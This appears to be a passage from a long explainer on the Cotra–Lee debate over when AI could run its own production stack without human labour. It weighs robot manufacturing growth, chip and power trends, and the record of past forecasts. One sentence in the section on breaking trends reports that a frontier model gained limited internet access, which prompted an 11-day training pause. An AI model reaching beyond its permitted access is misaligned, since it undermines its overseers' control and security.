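Cotra asked Lee to imagine that everyone agreed certain robots were as capable as human bodies, and that production was 1,000 in one year, 2,000 in the next and 4,000 in the year after. She asked whether he would extrapolate that growth to the number of robots that self-sufficient AI needs. Lee replied that growth in manufacturing is very predictable once it has started, though he still worried about repairs. They disagree about whether today's humanoids count as such robots. Cotra thinks they may, because better AI could make them useful, while Lee thinks their hands and durability are too far from a person's.

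A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose manufacturers make *P* useful robots in the first year and multiply their output by *g* every year. After *n* years they will have made

$$T=P\,\frac{g^{\,n}-1}{g-1}.$$

If *P* is 10,000 and output doubles every year (*g* = 2), the total is 10.2 million after ten years. If output doubles every two years (*g* = √2), the total takes between 17 and 18 years to reach ten million. Ten million is a reasonable target because Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people, and a robot working around the clock would put in about four times the hours of a full-time employee.

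| Share of today's robots that count as useful | Useful robots in the first year | Years to ten million, doubling yearly | Years to ten million, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 10.0 | 17.4 |
| One in ten | 1,000 | 13.3 | 24.0 |
| One in a hundred | 100 | 16.6 | 30.7 |
| None | 0 | 10.0 after the first 10,000 useful robots | 17.4 after the first 10,000 useful robots |

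If only a tenth of the robots counted today are useful, the forecast date moves back by only three to seven years. But if none are useful, the calculation cannot give a date, because the starting year is unknown. For example, if manufacturers made their first 10,000 useful robots in 2046, they would reach ten million in about 2056 or 2063.

The totals include robots that have broken down. If each robot lasted only a year, about half of the ten million would still be working after ten years of annual doubling. With output doubling every two years, about 30% would be.

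Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot with all the important abilities of a person to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable ones. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, reaching those totals would take 13 and 17 years, so he already accepts roughly this rate of manufacturing growth. Subtracting his 10 to 20 years from his 50-year median leaves 30 to 40 years, most of which is a wait for a robot with those abilities. Cotra's ten-year forecast leaves almost no time for such a wait, unless AI could manage with far fewer robots or with something other than robots.

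### Can intelligence make up for poor hardware?

Lee wrote on Twitter that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he expected it to lack bodies. Cotra replied that in such a world the AI systems might have plenty of bodies, since companies were already making about 10,000 humanoid robots a year and increasing production. Her forecast assumes that companies automate physical work and software at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent overall.

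AI may not stay at a human level while factories catch up. In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI takes less than four years to go from the human range to beyond the best human minds, and a 25% chance that it takes less than one. He expects companies to take longer than that to adopt human-level AI. If he is right, machines more capable than any human engineer would direct most of Lee's 10-to-20-year expansion, and the history of ordinary manufacturing would be a poor guide to its speed.

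In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for a physical economy that doubles every week, which would require technology nobody has. Binder's estimated doubling time of about a year relies on existing methods, so it is the safer figure for the early stages.

More intelligence would shorten some delays more than others. A superhuman engineer might design a better robot elbow in an afternoon, but would still have to run it for months to find out how it wears. It would also still depend on others for planning permission. Cotra also considers a second route, the tiny self-copying machines, and finds it hard to argue that its probability is very low. This would give her some reason to expect self-sufficiency earlier than Lee does, even if humanoid robots stopped improving.

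### When is it safe to extend a trend?

Extending a trend is reasonable under four conditions:

- the measure means the same thing throughout
- people know what causes the trend and expect the cause to continue
- there are enough data to distinguish a trend from a few lucky years
- no limit lies close ahead.

| Quantity | Stable measure? | Known cause? | Enough data? | Nearby limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
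| AI task length | Only up to about 16 hours | Partly | Several years, but the rate has changed | The tests are nearly too easy |
| Robot numbers | No, counts differ twofold | Yes, mass production | Only a few years | Demand, if robots are not useful |
| Robot reliability | No public measure | Partly | No | Unknown |
| Chips | Yes | Yes | Decades | Slow factory construction |
| Power | Yes | Yes | Decades | Grid connections and permits |

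The trends in chips and power meet the conditions well enough to support forecasts a few years ahead. The trend in task length meets them for perhaps a year, and only for work that resembles programming. The trend in robot numbers can help predict how many robots manufacturers will make, but not how many will be useful. Reliability, which Lee cares about more than almost anything else, does not meet the conditions at all.

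Cotra's own forecast of AI task length shows how much a projection depends on the years used to fit the trend. At the start of 2026, the best model's 50% time horizon was about five hours, and she predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she explains that the trend since 2019 implied about 16 hours, the trend since 2024 about 43, and the trend during 2025 alone about 54. Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours in February, and she soon guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

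That guess may be impossible to check, because METR's tests cannot measure horizons that long. The idea of a time horizon may also stop making sense. Debugging one program is hard to split up, but a project that takes one person a year usually divides into smaller jobs. If AI agents could coordinate well and reliably do jobs that take a person two weeks, they might make progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because someone has to divide up the project and keep all of it in mind.

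In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, say they do not know what time horizon would let an AI company replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now also extrapolate trends in revenue and in how much AI speeds up programmers. Naam's comparison with real work at OpenAI and Google is another reason to doubt that a longer horizon on tests means an equal gain at work.

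For robots, even the starting point is uncertain. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint both counted roughly 20,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, but a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a national industry body put the Chinese total above 40,000.

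China expects to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, while the two research firms forecast 50,000 to 60,000 shipments worldwide. Part of the difference may come from what each organisation counts as a humanoid. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* describes a company that doubled its total output from 5,000 to 10,000 in two weeks. Its robots are for consumers and start at about $3,000. Including companion robots in the count makes growth faster but adds no machines that could repair a power line.

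The research firm IDC counted about 25,000 robot shipments, more than five times as many as a year earlier, and forecasts 750,000 for 2030, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı*. To reach that forecast, shipments would have to double roughly every 13 months if they total 60,000 in 2026, or every 16 or 17 months if they total 100,000. IDC also found that the average price had fallen from $37,000 to $29,600. The lower figure matches total revenue divided by the number of robots, so the average could have fallen because customers chose smaller models, even if no model became cheaper.

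Extrapolating from electricity trends supports Lee's view. World consumption has grown by roughly 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years. Binder's forecast that American generation would double about four years after AGI arrived requires a sharp break from that trend. Cotra's test depends on how many people the chip and power industries need. Nobody tracks that number, and trends in chips and power don't reveal it.

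### Forecasts that keep AI as it is

Reasoning from present abilities can go badly wrong too. Binder complains that most economists avoid asking what full automation would do by assuming it will not happen. His example is a widely cited analysis in which a Nobel laureate estimated that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over ten years. Binder says the estimate essentially assumes that AI will keep its 2023 abilities for the whole decade. The best models of 2023 could manage programming tasks that take a person a few minutes, and within three years their successors could manage tasks that take a working day or more. Even so, the GDP estimate might still turn out to be right if companies are slow to use AI.

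Binder also recalls Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman, speaking "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy was an expert, but in a different kind of weapon. Lee's knowledge of delivery robots could mislead him in the same way if general-purpose AI changes how robots learn. But engineers understood the physics of a chain reaction before they built the bomb, and there is no equivalent theory of how to make a durable robot hand.

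Lee's argument is also a kind of extrapolation, because he bases it on how long earlier robots took to spread. He does not assume that AI will stay as it is, so the dispute is partly about which past developments to extrapolate from.

### Delivery robots, driverless cars and solar panels

About six years before the interview, Lee visited George Mason University in Virginia to see delivery robots made by a company called Starship, which were boxes on wheels that carried lunches at four miles an hour. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has since become far bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects that the company needed time to make the robots reliable and easy to repair, that people still had to look after them, and that profits were thin.

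The delivery robots are an awkward case for Cotra because they needed no breakthrough in hardware. They are a weaker guide to chip factories, because AI companies would pay a great deal for more chips, while a cheap lunch delivery saves only a few dollars.

A different problem with forecasting driverless cars was that a modest mistake about the rate of improvement could move the date by years. Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's software handled about 99% of situations correctly, and people tried to predict when it would handle 99.99%. That requires a hundredfold cut in errors, or between six and seven halvings, which takes almost seven years if errors halve every year and 13 if they halve every two years. Waymo's cars now work, but Lee expects the company to need years more to build enough of them and get regulators' approval.

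By contrast, official forecasts repeatedly underestimated how fast solar panels would spread. The panels' price has fallen by roughly 20% each time the total number produced has doubled, a rate that cuts the price to about a ninth after ten doublings. But solar panels already worked when their rapid growth began, and even an inefficient one produces useful electricity, whereas a robot that drops one wafer in a hundred may be worse than no robot. Solar panels are therefore a good guide to how fast companies could make humanoids, and Waymo is a better guide to how long it could take to make them dependable.

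### How good are forecasts of AI?

Recent forecasts about AI have been fairly accurate on test results and much less accurate on AI's effects on the world. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom worked in AI or had studied it.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | When people made the forecasts | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
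| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55–72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2–24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

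Among the tests, forecasters made their largest error on Cybench. Based on the reasons some of them gave, Epoch AI thinks many ignored the existing trend because the tasks looked hard. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. On SWE-bench, some forecasters expected scores to keep climbing steeply, and their forecasts were too high. Relying on how hard the tasks looked and relying on a trend both led to errors, though the error was nearly three times as large on Cybench as on SWE-bench.

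People who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 predicted the next year's benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Their accuracy therefore gives little reason to trust one group's date for full automation over the other's. Cotra, who came third in the survey, overestimated almost every benchmark score but expected only $17 billion in revenue.

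Panels of established experts have tended to underestimate AI. Epoch AI mentions a study in which superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and biologists drastically underestimated how much AI could help with biological work. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel LEAP, says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

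Detailed scenarios have a mixed record. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in its scenario *AI 2027*. The best SWE-bench score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. Progress on coding time horizons matched the group's model but was a third slower than in its published graph, which contained an error.

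*Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, has also held up fairly well so far. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* rates three of its major predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade. Two remain open and two are too early to judge. Neither this scorecard nor AI 2027's grading tests Cotra's forecast very well, because the evidence so far is mainly about software, money and computing rather than mines and repair robots.

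The AI Futures Project has often changed its forecast dates, which moved later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo then moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he cut the time horizon he thought necessary for such AI from three years to one.

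In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of it arriving in 2027 a little below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he worries that some people are overreacting and notes that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can greatly change the forecast date.

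A forecast that one report can move by a year or more must rest on rather little evidence, even if it is right to change a forecast when new evidence arrives. Anthropic had also removed the most important evidence from the public version of the report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also said that the debate urgently needs much more and better evidence. Her remark about superintelligence concerns software, so it does not give a new date for self-sufficient AI, though much more capable AI in 2027 would make her ten-year forecast more likely to come true.

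### Other forecasts of self-sufficiency

Few people have put a date on exactly this milestone. Yamakawa used answers from language models to estimate that it would take more than 100 years if AI had to develop the technology without human help. The closest forecast from a large group comes from the survey that Epoch AI reviewed. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 90% expected this by 2040. The definition seems to include physical work. Such machines could run the AI production stack once companies had built and installed enough of them, so these respondents are at least as optimistic as Cotra about the technology. They were an unusual group, recruited mainly through one organisation's newsletter and X posts.

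The LEAP panel is more cautious. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* gives a median AGI date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Both dates fall between Cotra's and Lee's dates for self-sufficiency. But LEAP's definition of AGI covers mainly non-physical occupations, so self-sufficient AI would presumably come later still, and the forecasts don't indicate how much later. In April and May 2026, the panel expected AI to have a greater impact in 2040 than it had expected nine months earlier.

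### What could break the trends?

The simplest way for developers to interrupt a trend is to pause training deliberately. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. It tightened security and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If time horizons double every four months, an 11-day delay makes them about 6% shorter than they would have been. A pause would have to last for decades to bring Cotra's forecast in line with Lee's.

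Zvi reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, has called for a longer pause, lasting until alignment and security are in a much better state. But a pause in training need not stop anyone from building robots, chip factories or power stations. If physical industry is the slower half of the problem, as Lee thinks, AI companies could pause training for several years and delay self-sufficiency by less than that.

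Governments might slow adoption instead. Cotra expects this to delay the AI industry by a couple of years at most. She argues that AI companies are less closely regulated than industries that deal with the public, and that they like new technology. They are already automating their own research as fast as they can. If a supplier was slow to automate, AI companies could try to do its work themselves. She also expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the stack by then, so companies could quickly replace those systems with better ones.

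Her argument is convincing for AI research and chip design, where the same companies often do both. It is less convincing for mines and power grids, which governments regulate closely and which mostly serve other customers. An AI company can buy a power station, but it would struggle to take over every small firm that makes valves for chemical plants. Because her test requires every essential input, the slowest supplier could determine when it is met.

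Weak profits could also end a trend, as they may have done for Starship, but AI software companies' revenue is growing quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. This revenue may not turn into profit, because both companies have to pay for enormous amounts of computing, but such growth makes it easier to raise money for more chips and power.

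Robot makers have much less revenue. Yeniçağ puts the whole humanoid industry's revenue for the first half of 2026 at just over $740 million, a rate of about $1.5 billion a year, which is less than 4% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. Chinese customers bought 78% of the robots, and one source of demand was the "robot schools" that China's government has set up to train AI for physical work. Those purchases might lead to better robots, but they do not show that the present ones do enough useful work to justify their cost. Shipments could fall if governments and curious customers stopped buying before factories started.

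### What both debaters would watch

When Clara Collier asked what would show over the next two or three years whether Cotra's forecast was on track, Cotra and Lee mostly agreed. They would watch:

- how many humanoid robots manufacturers make
- what the robots can do, especially with their hands
- how much they cost and how easily someone can repair them.

Cotra would expect self-sufficiency later, at least by the robot route, if general-purpose robots stopped improving. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not amazing. Shipments roughly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026 by several counts, so perhaps he should already have adjusted his forecast a little. But he had in mind robots that were cheap and reliable enough to be worth having despite their poor hands. Prices are becoming reasonable, but manufacturers have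 not published enough about breakdowns to show whether the robots are reliable.

Cotra and Lee still disagree about how much it would matter if specialised machines spread while humanoids remained rare. Cotra also wants to know why robot hands are not better. If a company could build an excellent hand now by spending $100 million, the obstacle is mainly a lack of customers, and growing demand could remove it quickly. If nobody could build one even with that much money, the long wait Lee expects becomes much more plausible.
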